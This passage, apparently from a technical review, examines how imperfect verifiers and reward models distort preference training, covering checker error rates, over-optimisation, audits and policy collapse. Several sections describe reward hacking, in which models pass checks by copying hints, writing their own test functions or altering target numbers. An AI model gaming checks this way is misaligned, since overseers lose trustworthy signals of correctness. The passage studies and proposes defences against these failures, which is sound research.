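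How often checkers reject correct answers depends heavily on the problems and the software. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics. On a broader set of questions, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a widely used checker from Hugging Face recognised only 47%. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and the four set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one set-up, whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop, caused 93% of the failures. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so Xin's figures do not estimate how often such errors occur during training.

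The closest measurement for preference pairs comes from *TinyV*, in which Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models considered 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. Any of these answers could have been used as the rejected half of a pair.

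False negatives affect hard and easy prompts differently. Let γ be the chance that a correct answer fails, and suppose that ε is zero and the errors are independent. With γ = 0.1, a hard prompt with α = 0.05 has a mixed outcome 52% of the time at N = 16, compared with 56% with a perfect checker. Slightly more sampling would make up for this small loss.

Easy prompts are a bigger problem. A prompt that the policy always solves should produce no preference pair, but if the checker rejects 10% of correct answers (γ = 0.1), it produces one 18% of the time at N = 2 and 81% of the time at N = 16. Both answers in that pair are correct, so training on it only teaches the policy to prefer the form that the checker accepts. When the policy solves a prompt 95% of the time (α = 0.95), about two-thirds of the failing answers are still correct. Increasing N therefore adds false positives to the chosen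 answers for hard prompts and false negatives to the rejected answers for easy ones.

In practice the errors are correlated, because a checker that can't parse one correct answer will often fail on others to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures among eight answers to one prompt, though shared difficulty may account for some of it. Correlated errors produce fewer pairs in which both answers are correct than independent errors would, but they can remove a solvable prompt however many answers are sampled.

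Xu and colleagues saw this loss while training 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO and eight answers per prompt. Early in training, the checker marked all eight answers wrong on 50% of the prompts, whereas the language models did so on only 35%. The experiment probably overstates the loss for an ordinary training set because it used problems with low measured pass rates, which the checker is more likely to handle badly.

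On a prompt with a given α, false negatives also make false positives a larger share of the passing answers, because they remove correct answers from the pool. The ratio of wrong to right answers among those that pass becomes

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha\,(1-\gamma)}$$

A checker that recognises only half of the correct answers therefore doubles this ratio. But Rao and colleagues' point estimate starts from an observed pass rate of 1/N and assumes γ = 0, so a higher γ would lower it. If correct answers often fail the check, the same pass rate implies a higher α, and a smaller share of the accepted answers are false positives. With ε = 0.05 and N = 4, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the estimate from 16% to about 11%.

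### Tests for code

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error. They run a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program passes if none of those inputs exposes its bug. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that more extensive tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong.

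Better test suites exist. *CodeContests+* (2025) checked its tests against samples of correct and incorrect contest submissions, and used the results to select problems with reliable tests. *AetherCode* (2025) reports tests that pass every correct program in its collection and reject every incorrect one. These suites could still miss a bug that appeared in none of the programs used to check them, and a policy that writes many programs per problem has more chances to produce such a bug.

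When a model also writes the tests, some expected outputs can be wrong. A wrong expected output fails correct programs and helps programs that make the same mistake. *X-Coder* (2026) sets each test's expected output by majority vote among several generated solutions. With eight solutions, the vote was wrong for 5.27% of test outputs. If a problem had 20 such tests and the errors were independent, only about a third of test suites would contain no mistakes. Errors probably cluster on hard problems, so the real share should be higher, but the hard problems would have the worst tests.

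### Repeated attempts before DPO-R1

Before DPO-R1, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already linked late passes to wrong answers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, which studied models that keep writing programs until one passes the tests. They generated at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and a larger hidden set to check whether passing programs were correct. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts because models solved the easy tasks early, and passing programs for the remaining tasks were more often wrong.

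Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and did not count computing time. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. At a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. The false-positive rate climbed steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

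The averaged formula gives a similar pattern, with a ratio of wrong to right answers of εN among prompts that first pass on attempt N. If each false positive does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while cεN is below 1, so the best limit is about 1/(cε) attempts. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 20 attempts when c = 1 and five when c = 4.

Nobody knows the right value of c for preference training. A user who receives a faulty program suffers its full effects, whereas a faulty preference pair is one of thousands. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that false positives would also harm training data, but they did not train any models, and their tests had no false negatives, which simplifies the trade-off.

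Preference pairs from a very noisy verifier can still be useful if each answer gets many checks. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise hospital stays. Their verifier checked each claim in a summary against the patient's records, and only about 29% of its high-confidence error flags were right. They combined the checks into a score for each summary and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and a similar number of claims. After DPO, the share of claims that a separate judge model found unsupported fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. A final-answer check on a maths problem gives only one pass or fail result per solution, so there are no multiple results to average within a solution.

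## Reward hacking when selection or training pushes harder on an imperfect score

A reward model or verifier only estimates whether an answer is good, and its errors matter more as optimisation gets stronger. A larger pool can contain more overrated answers, and training then makes similar answers more common. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the model does the task no better. At the pool sizes common in preference training, selection alone seldom seems to lower true quality. Training is the greater risk, especially when a verifier keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer.

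### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer in a pool usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. With 5 answers, the winner's true quality is on average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, and its score overstates that quality by the same amount. With 200 answers, both figures rise to 1.94.

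The answer picked from the larger pool is therefore more overrated, but it is still better. True quality falls only if the errors are distributed differently, for example if they have a longer upper tail than quality, or if they vary more among bad answers than among good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described such a fall in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and optimised answers against other reward models trained on its preferences. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, their curve for best-of-N is

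$$\text{gain in true reward}=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The gain rises at first almost in proportion to d, peaks at d = a/(2b), and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence of best-of-N grows only with log N, the fall is slow. If the peak came at 19 answers, 5 answers would give 87% of the maximum gain and 200 answers would still give 78%. The gain would not disappear until about 8,000. An experiment that stops at N = 16 could easily miss a decline of this shape.

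### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons, and each possible answer has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. No policy within K nats of the original can then gain more than

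$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines two limits. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The comparisons also involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

Suppose the comparisons include 20 relevant answers. The data limit then equals the divergence limit at 3.04 nats, and the largest possible gain is 2.47σ. Best-of-N reaches this divergence with about 56 answers. With 80 relevant answers, four times as many, the largest possible gain is 2.96σ, only about 20% higher.

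Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget with log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks over-optimisation. Their theorem puts an upper bound on true reward but doesn't show that true reward falls when the budget is larger. It also covers the case where the reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. The policy's expected score then equals its expected true reward, and optimising harder can't lower either. True reward can therefore decline only if the reward model's scores differ from those expected values, as a trained network's often do.

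The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each trained model was then tested on 128 new prompts to find the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. Both fitted far better than √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). For the two larger models, √log M fitted better than log M when the labels were clean.

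Noisy labels did not change the form of the law. When random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels in one set of runs, √log M still explained about 95% of the variation. In the theory, noise does not change the upper limit but reduces the gain that the construction guarantees. However, the experiments increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets were also more varied.

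### Correct and wrong answers compete in the upper tail

When a reward model selects one answer to a maths problem from several samples, the selection succeeds only if the highest-scoring answer is correct. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) therefore compare the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. With two samples, selection is more accurate than a single attempt if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With a very large number of samples, accuracy depends only on the extreme upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. Whether selection helps with two samples doesn't determine whether it helps with very many, so there are four possible patterns.

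| Usual winner between one correct and one wrong answer | Group with the stronger upper tail | Typical accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls |

A small example shows how best-of-N accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct and score 7, 69% contain ordinary mistakes and score 5, and 1% contain an error that the reward model overrates and score 9. Best-of-N picks a correct answer when the pool contains at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

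| N | Correct answer wins | Ordinary mistake wins | Overrated mistake wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 47.6% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 87.1% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 52.6% | under 0.1% | 47.4% |
| 200 | 13.4% | under 0.1% | 86.6% |

Accuracy peaks at 88.0% when the reward model chooses from 10 answers. In ordinary comparisons it scores a correct answer above a wrong one 98.6% of the time, but that is weak evidence of how well it ranks the top answers in a large pool. The wrong answers it selects also change, from nearly all ordinary mistakes at N = 2 to nearly all containing the same convincing error at N = 16. This change may matter more for preference training than the total number of mistakes, because a policy can learn a consistent error.

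Real scores vary continuously. If both groups follow normal distributions, the highest of n scores lies near μ + σ√(2 log n), so the mean matters most in small pools and the spread in large ones. Accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. The two maxima meet at roughly

$$n^{*}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

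where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This estimate is extremely sensitive to the spreads. Yano and colleagues report score statistics for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on three sets of answers. Using those averages, n* is about 125 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and about 25,000 for the same model on MATH. For Pythia-12B on MATH, it is larger than any pool anyone could sample. Individual problems will differ from these averages, and on GSM8K the scores were skewed towards low values, so their upper tails are probably shorter than a normal distribution would suggest.

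In 70.8% of the combinations of problem and model, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger variance, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. Average accuracy still kept improving. Over 2,878 combinations, selection with the Skywork model was right 33.5% of the time with 32 answers and 39.5% with 8,192. In the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy stayed near 16% up to about 500 answers and then fell to 4.9% at 8,192. Some of that fall is expected because these cases were picked for showing reward hacking. These results give little reason to expect selection alone to do harm with the pools of 2 to 30 answers that most preference training uses.

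### Training goes further than selection

According to the formula from Pan and colleagues, DPO at β = 0.1 on best-of-16 answers paired with random ones can move a policy as far as best-of-151 sampling. The table shows the formula's results for the example above, with scores varied slightly within each group to avoid ties.

| N | Chosen answers that are correct | Accuracy of the policy that minimises the DPO loss |
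|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| 8 | 87.1% | 49.0% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 21.9% |

The budget with the cleanest chosen answers is far from the best one if training runs to the optimum. Real training stops earlier, so the right-hand column shows the direction of the risk but does not predict actual results. The column also does not apply to a pass/fail verifier, because all passing answers get the same score.

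### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

The damage from a verifier's errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a random 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts a random 10% of wrong ones, on a problem the policy solves half the time. In each preference pair, the chosen answer then has a 90% chance of being correct, and the rejected answer a 90% chance of being wrong. About 81% of pairs have the right order, 1% have it reversed, and in the other 18% the two answers are both correct or both wrong. These errors slow learning, but they don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer.

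Suppose the checker accepts every answer that has a certain flaw. Those answers can be chosen but never rejected, so every pair that includes one trains the policy to produce the flaw. More data from the same checker does not correct this. Rao and colleagues created an error of this kind when they made 0 the reference answer on a fifth of their prompts, which may be why accuracy fell so far in their N = 2 run.

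Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, summarise three 2026 papers on how verifier errors affect reinforcement learning. Plesner and colleagues found that verifier noise of up to 20% left validation reward within one point of clean training. Rad and colleagues concluded that noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends, as long as correct answers are still more likely to pass than wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors instead and found that they could delay training, stop its progress or make it collapse, depending on which errors were introduced.

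### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a faulty verifier makes a model worse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning automatic checks such as matching a final answer.) Let p be the pass rate over all prompts and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The policy is then correct with probability p(1 − q). Correctness falls while the pass rate rises if

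$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}>0$$

The left side is the correctness lost because wrong answers make up a larger share of the passes, and the middle term is the correctness gained because more answers pass. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 80% while the share of passes that are wrong grows from 10% to 50%, the average reward rises by 30 points but correctness falls from 45% to 40%.

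Two effects determine whether the share of wrong answers that pass grows. First, these answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so a large share tends to grow. Second, learning to produce correct answers instead of rejected ones can move the policy towards or away from the wrong answers that pass. If those wrong answers look like correct ones with one step missing, general improvement may make them more common too.

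In their simplest simulation, a small decision problem with exact gradients, the outcome depended on the share of passing answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. This is another reason to worry about prompts that pass only after many attempts, where about half of the passing answers can be wrong. But the simulation tracked the share over the whole problem set, and in a real training set the easier prompts keep the average much lower.

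Moya and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before GRPO, the model had trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Because this set-up makes hacking unusually easy, the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

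The training record alone can't show whether the verifier is passing wrong answers. The same verifier could be used in two possible worlds, one where every answer it passes is correct and another where some are wrong. Training depends only on the verifier's rewards, so it produces the same answers, pass rates and gradients in both worlds, and an alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers in some possible world.

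This is a worst-case argument that assumes no information beyond what the verifier provides. Reading the solutions, running a second checker or using a hidden test set can each distinguish the two worlds. But the argument does show that a rising pass rate and a small KL divergence, though often taken as reassurance, are not enough to show that training is going well.

### How an error spreads between prompts

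One line of theory predicts that training won't change the relative proportions of passing answers. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the probability of every passing answer to a prompt rises by the same factor. If a tenth of the passing answers contained a particular error before training, a tenth would still contain it afterwards. Li, Pandey and Chen use this result as a baseline and ask why real training departs from it.

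They attribute this to the model using one set of parameters for all prompts. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update also makes that answer more likely on others, and when the verifier rejects it, the update makes it less likely on all of them. In the simplest version of their analysis, a shared error tends to spread if the verifier accepts it on a fraction of prompts larger than the average pass rate. An error accepted on 30% of prompts would then spread while the average pass rate is 20% and shrink once that rate is above 30%. A prompt has little influence on this if the model almost never makes the error there.

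They tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a transformer of 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. In every run, the verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem. The runs differed in whether each problem had its own wrong answer or several or all of the problems shared the same one.

| | Different error on each problem | Same error on all 64 problems |
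|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of accepted answers after training | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The wrong share was about 12.8% before training, so training suppressed the isolated errors. The shared error grew slightly on average, but the ten runs varied widely and the median run ended below its starting level. The contrast was much stronger with GRPO, where the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points at one extreme and rose by 66 at the other. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the effect of sharing an error disappeared.

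The same experiment shows why counting a verifier's errors can mislead. Li, Pandey and Chen started with a model whose initial training had taught it one shared error and one isolated error per problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with each of two corrected verifiers, one that no longer accepted the shared error and one that no longer accepted the isolated errors. Both corrections removed the same number of errors, but accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the isolated errors removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. For a maths checker, this suggests looking first for habits that pass on many problems, such as guessing a small whole number.

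A stronger KL penalty was not a reliable defence. When errors were isolated, it kept the policy close to its original mix of answers, which stopped training from suppressing the errors, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The results also depended on the learning rate, and even isolated errors grew at the two largest rates. Two-digit answers from a tiny network also differ greatly from long mathematical solutions, where a shared error would be a style of reasoning rather than an identical string.

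### What carries over to preference pairs

Nearly all this evidence on training comes from GRPO and similar online methods. The argument about the training record applies directly to DPO, because pairs built from a verifier's results contain no other information about correctness. Errors can also spread between prompts in the same general way, because DPO too updates one set of parameters for all prompts.

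DPO with one pair per prompt may push less against a shared error than GRPO does. If a flawed answer passes on some prompts and fails on others, GRPO pushes it down wherever it fails in a group that also contains passing answers, whereas DPO does so only when the script picks it as the rejected answer.

DPO also gives less weight than GRPO to a rare pass. In a GRPO group of 16, a passing answer has a normalised advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, compared with 0.97 if eight answers pass. If the only pass is a wrong answer that was accepted, GRPO therefore reinforces it strongly. A DPO pair starts each round with the same weight however many answers passed.

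Online training and iterative DPO also differ in timing. In online training, an error that becomes more common soon appears often in the next batch of answers. In iterative DPO, this feedback happens only once per round, and developers can check the data before each round. Iterative DPO is still vulnerable, because the pairs in a single round can already contain many examples of the same error.

### More preference data and earlier stopping

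If a reward model does the scoring, the obvious remedy is to train it on more comparisons, though the law from Aouad and colleagues suggests that adding data brings slow returns. Retraining the reward model between rounds on the current policy's answers could correct a specific overrated error much faster than the law implies, because the law assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the answers' quality, whereas retraining deliberately collects comparisons where the policy has moved. In the example with scores of 5, 7 and 9, a reward model that learned to score the convincing error at 5 would remove the decline.

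Stopping sampling early can limit reward hacking, but it doesn't fix the imperfect score. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores of the answers sampled so far and assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. They stop sampling when the other distribution is wider and the pool has reached the estimated n*. With the Skywork model and up to 8,192 answers, this raised accuracy on the hacking cases from 4.9% to 8.6% and used 28% fewer samples, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 39.5% to 39.4%. The method needs at least 32 answers before it can stop, so it would have no effect on most preference-training pools, which are smaller than that.

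### Audits by a stronger checker

Audits can show which passing answers are wrong, information that the training record lacks. Moya and colleagues gave GRPO the true labels of some passing answers and added a correction that lowers the probability of the wrong ones. They first removed the part of the correction that would change the pass rate, so that, to a first approximation, any probability taken from wrong passing answers goes to correct ones. In the digit task, auditing every passing answer raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The theory assumes that no correct answer fails the verifier, which is often untrue in mathematics.

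Random audits did much worse in a more realistic test. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, where the model could pass by writing its own test function. They began from a checkpoint at which the model already cheated this way in 24.2% of its training answers, and used each problem's real test suite as the stronger checker. Each method could audit about a third of the passing answers over 40 training steps.

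| Answers audited | Cheating answers in the last ten steps, three runs |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |

The best method also used about half as many audits as the others, because its budget shrank as cheating became rarer. Groups with few passes are good to audit because GRPO reinforces an undetected cheat most strongly there.

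The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of which answers to audit. A passing program earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passing answers in a group are cheats and the audit lowers their reward to 0.5, every answer that compiled has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Li, Wang and colleagues instead gave each detected cheat −2.5, which reverses the original update because it is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. When detected cheats received 0.5, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups.

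They also tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic puzzles, where the model could cheat by changing the target number. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes used 28% as many checks as auditing every passing answer, and accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points. Two other methods scaled up the corrections from random audits to match a full audit on average. They also reduced cheating, but their accuracy ended 6 to 12 points lower. The stronger checker in both tasks was nearly perfect, which is harder to achieve for written proofs.

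Developers using DPO could audit the data before training and would need to check only the chosen answers. In Rao and colleagues' N = 16 run on Llama, a full audit would cover about 16,000 answers per round instead of all 640,000. It would still make sense to start with the prompts that had the fewest passes, because passing answers to those prompts are more often wrong.

If an audit shows that a prompt's only passing answer is wrong, the prompt has no correct answer left to form a pair. Dropping the prompt stops training from reinforcing the error but doesn't train the model against it. To do that, the developer needs a correct answer to pair with the wrong one. This could be a human-written solution, like those Pang and colleagues added on GSM8K, or a corrected version of the wrong answer.

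## Policy collapse over repeated rounds of training

Policy collapse is a lasting loss of accuracy, diversity or fluency during training. Researchers use the term for different events, from a drop of about a point in accuracy to a model that repeats one token forever. In iterative DPO with clean labels and a large sampling budget, the reported declines are small. The severe breakdowns come from training with other loss functions for many passes over the same data, or from too high a learning rate.

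### Four failures and their measurements

| Failure | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Falling accuracy | Share of test problems solved in one attempt, after each round |
| Falling diversity | Share of problems solved at least once in n attempts (pass@n), compared with single-attempt accuracy |
| Falling probability of chosen answers | Log probability of the chosen answers during training |
| Degenerate text | Repetition, near-empty answers, and how unlikely the samples are under the original model |

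These failures can occur separately, and a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. Suppose a policy solves each of 100 problems 30% of the time, so 16 attempts at each solve nearly all of them. If training leaves it solving 60 problems every time and the other 40 never, its single-attempt accuracy doubles to 60%, but 16 attempts now solve only 60 problems. This policy would also yield no preference pairs in the next round, however large N is.

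A test that only counts repetition can easily miss degenerate text. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B with SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference policy. Only 0.7% of the trained model's samples were repetitive or nearly empty, but many were strings of unrelated words. A reward model scored the new samples above the original model's on just 7% of prompts. The new samples also had very low probability under the original model, which exposed the problem.

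### How both answers in a pair can become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen answer's log ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. A language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from shared parameters, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make a similar chosen answer less likely. This would not happen if every answer had its own adjustable score, because each update would then make the chosen answer more likely.

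In a simple example, a policy has four possible answers to one prompt. The preference pair consists of A, a correct solution, which is chosen, and B, a similar solution with a mistake, which is rejected. The other two answers are C, a correct solution by another method, and D, a garbled string. A single number, h, represents the shared parameters. It adds h to A's score, 2h to B's, 0 to C's and −h to D's, and the policy converts the four scores into probabilities with a softmax.

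A's score minus B's equals a constant minus h, so DPO lowers h. With β = 0.1, this happens:

| h | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (correct) | D (garbled) | DPO loss | Accuracy (A or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.693 | 79.0% |
| −1 | 24.9% | 4.6% | 65.9% | 4.6% | 0.644 | 90.8% |
| −2 | 10.4% | 0.7% | 74.8% | 14.2% | 0.598 | 85.1% |
| −3 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 63.8% | 32.9% | 0.554 | 67.1% |
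| −4 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 41.3% | 57.9% | 0.513 | 42.1% |

Reducing h by 1 lowers A's score by one nat and B's by two. The gap between them widens, so the loss falls, but both become less likely relative to C and D. At first, most of the probability they lose goes to C, and accuracy rises. Later, most of it goes to D, and accuracy drops below its starting level while the loss keeps falling. By the last row, the pair's weight in the DPO update has declined only from 0.50 to 0.40, so training would continue in the same direction.

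A falling probability for the chosen answers is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, since it occurs both when the model is improving and when it is getting worse. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, the more accurate of two runs assigned lower probability to the chosen answers.

This movement is called likelihood displacement. According to Li and colleagues, Razin and others predict it from the similarity between the two answers' internal representations. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of rejected tokens moves probability to tokens the model already favours, as happens with C. Li and colleagues describe probability moving to a token more like D, one that was far less likely than the favourites under the original model, typically by 17 to 39 nats.

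### Collapse onto one token

The main experiment used 5,383 driving situations, each with four answers ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. Llama-2-7B learned the ranking through a loss that compares the answers' average log probability per token, without a reference policy. After 504 updates, it picked the best answer in 99.5% of unseen lists. But almost everything it wrote was the token "textt" repeated. That token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

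Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of them collapsed. Twelve of those collapsed onto a single token, while most samples from Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash".

| Passes over the data | Models first seen to collapse |
|---|---|
| 3 | LLaMA-1-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B |
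| 9 | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-3-7B |
| 18 | TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, OLMo-2-7B |
| No collapse | Llama-3.2-3B (up to 18 passes), Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini (up to 9) |

The study's "base budget" is three passes over a fixed data set. It is separate from N, which stayed at four answers per driving prompt throughout. The study did not test TinyLlama and the three smallest Qwen models between 3 and 18 passes, so their collapse may have begun much earlier than the table suggests.

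The proposed cause is a shift in the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes a score for each possible next token. Training moved this vector by nearly the same amount at every position, on every prompt, and for chosen and rejected answers alike. Li and colleagues call this shared movement the common-mode offset. In four collapsing runs, adding the offset alone to the original model lowered the log probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. A loss that depends only on the gap therefore does little to stop this shift.

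The offset can cause collapse once it raises one token's score by more than the original model's preference for its top token. In 510 training snapshots, no token dominated the rejected answers before its offset reached this threshold at the typical position. Llama-3.2-3B went well past the threshold and still wrote fluently, so crossing it is not enough by itself to cause collapse.

Intervention tests support the causal claim fairly strongly. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model caused the same collapse, but random shifts of equal size did not. Li and colleagues also subtracted the offset's contribution to the token scores while the collapsed Llama-2 model generated text for 60 unseen prompts.

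| Subtracted during generation | Degenerate samples | Log probability of chosen answers, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.4 |
| Only the dominant token's share | 22% | −8.7 |
| Half of the offset's effect | 0% | −4.7 |
| All of the offset's effect | 7% | −5.3 |

Removing only the dominant token's share of the effect let another rare token take its place in some samples. Removing half of the whole effect restored normal text without retraining, but the model still did not answer in the required format, which it had never learned.

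### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

The same study trained Llama-2-7B with different losses on pairs of chat answers. After nine passes with ordinary DPO, only 1% of the model's samples were degenerate. A reward model rated its samples above the original model's on 66% of prompts.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap each loss requires before a pair loses nearly all its influence. They set this point at a scaled gap of 5, where a pair's weight is about 1% of its starting value. The required gap is about 42 nats per token for their own loss, with β = 0.12, and about 2.4 for SimPO. DPO adds up the log probabilities over the whole answer, so at β = 0.1 the required 50 nats are spread over some 182 tokens, or about 0.3 nats each. SimPO's results fall between those of the other two losses, as expected under this explanation. When training updated all the model's parameters,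 SimPO produced no dominant token after three passes, but 80% of its samples were degenerate after nine.

The reference policy did not provide the protection. Adding one to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate.

DPO-R1 looks much closer to the healthy runs than to the collapsing ones. At β = 0.1, a 300-token solution needs a gap of about 0.17 nats per token. The gap resets every round because the reference policy changes, but even four full rounds in the same direction would add up to only 0.67 nats per token. Iteration also provides a safeguard that training on a fixed data set lacks. If the policy started repeating one token, those answers would fail the verifier and could appear as rejected answers in the next round. Li and colleagues did not test this because they trained on fixed answers.

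A larger N could still contribute to collapse indirectly, because more pairs usually mean more updates. When training updated all the parameters, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate summed over all updates, so extra updates would bring a vulnerable loss closer to its threshold. Fixing the number of updates would remove this effect.

Across 17 Llama-2 training runs on chat data, the models with the highest preference accuracy on unseen pairs of answers tended to write the worst samples, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79 under two reward models. The runs used different losses, so the correlation partly reflects the choice of loss. Even so, a developer who tracked only preference accuracy would have picked some of the most damaged models. Developers can avoid this mistake by testing the policy on problems it must solve by writing an answer, as the mathematics studies do.

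### Accuracy from round to round

With clean labels and N = 16, DPO-R1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 17.9% to 21.5% in the first round. After the fourth round, the score was 20.7%. The policy had lost 0.8 points of its 3.6-point gain, a small decline that is far from collapse.

Rao and colleagues call this "classic overfitting". They argue that as the model improves, 16 attempts yield more answers with a correct result but broken reasoning, and that these answers degrade the training signal. They do not report the share of such answers in each round, and their argument is incomplete. On any one prompt, as a policy gets better at correct reasoning, a smaller share of its correct results should come from broken reasoning. The share in the training set could still grow if easy prompts drop out because the policy always solves them, or if training spreads the broken reasoning.

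The number of updates is at least as plausible a cause, since the difference between budgets disappeared when every run used 5,000 pairs. Four rounds of training also do not always lead to decline, since a method in the same study that corrects failed answers improved in every round, from 19.8% to 22.2%.

Nor does a large N make later rounds harmful in general. *Building Math Agents* used N = 30 and its Gemma model improved in all three rounds:

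| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
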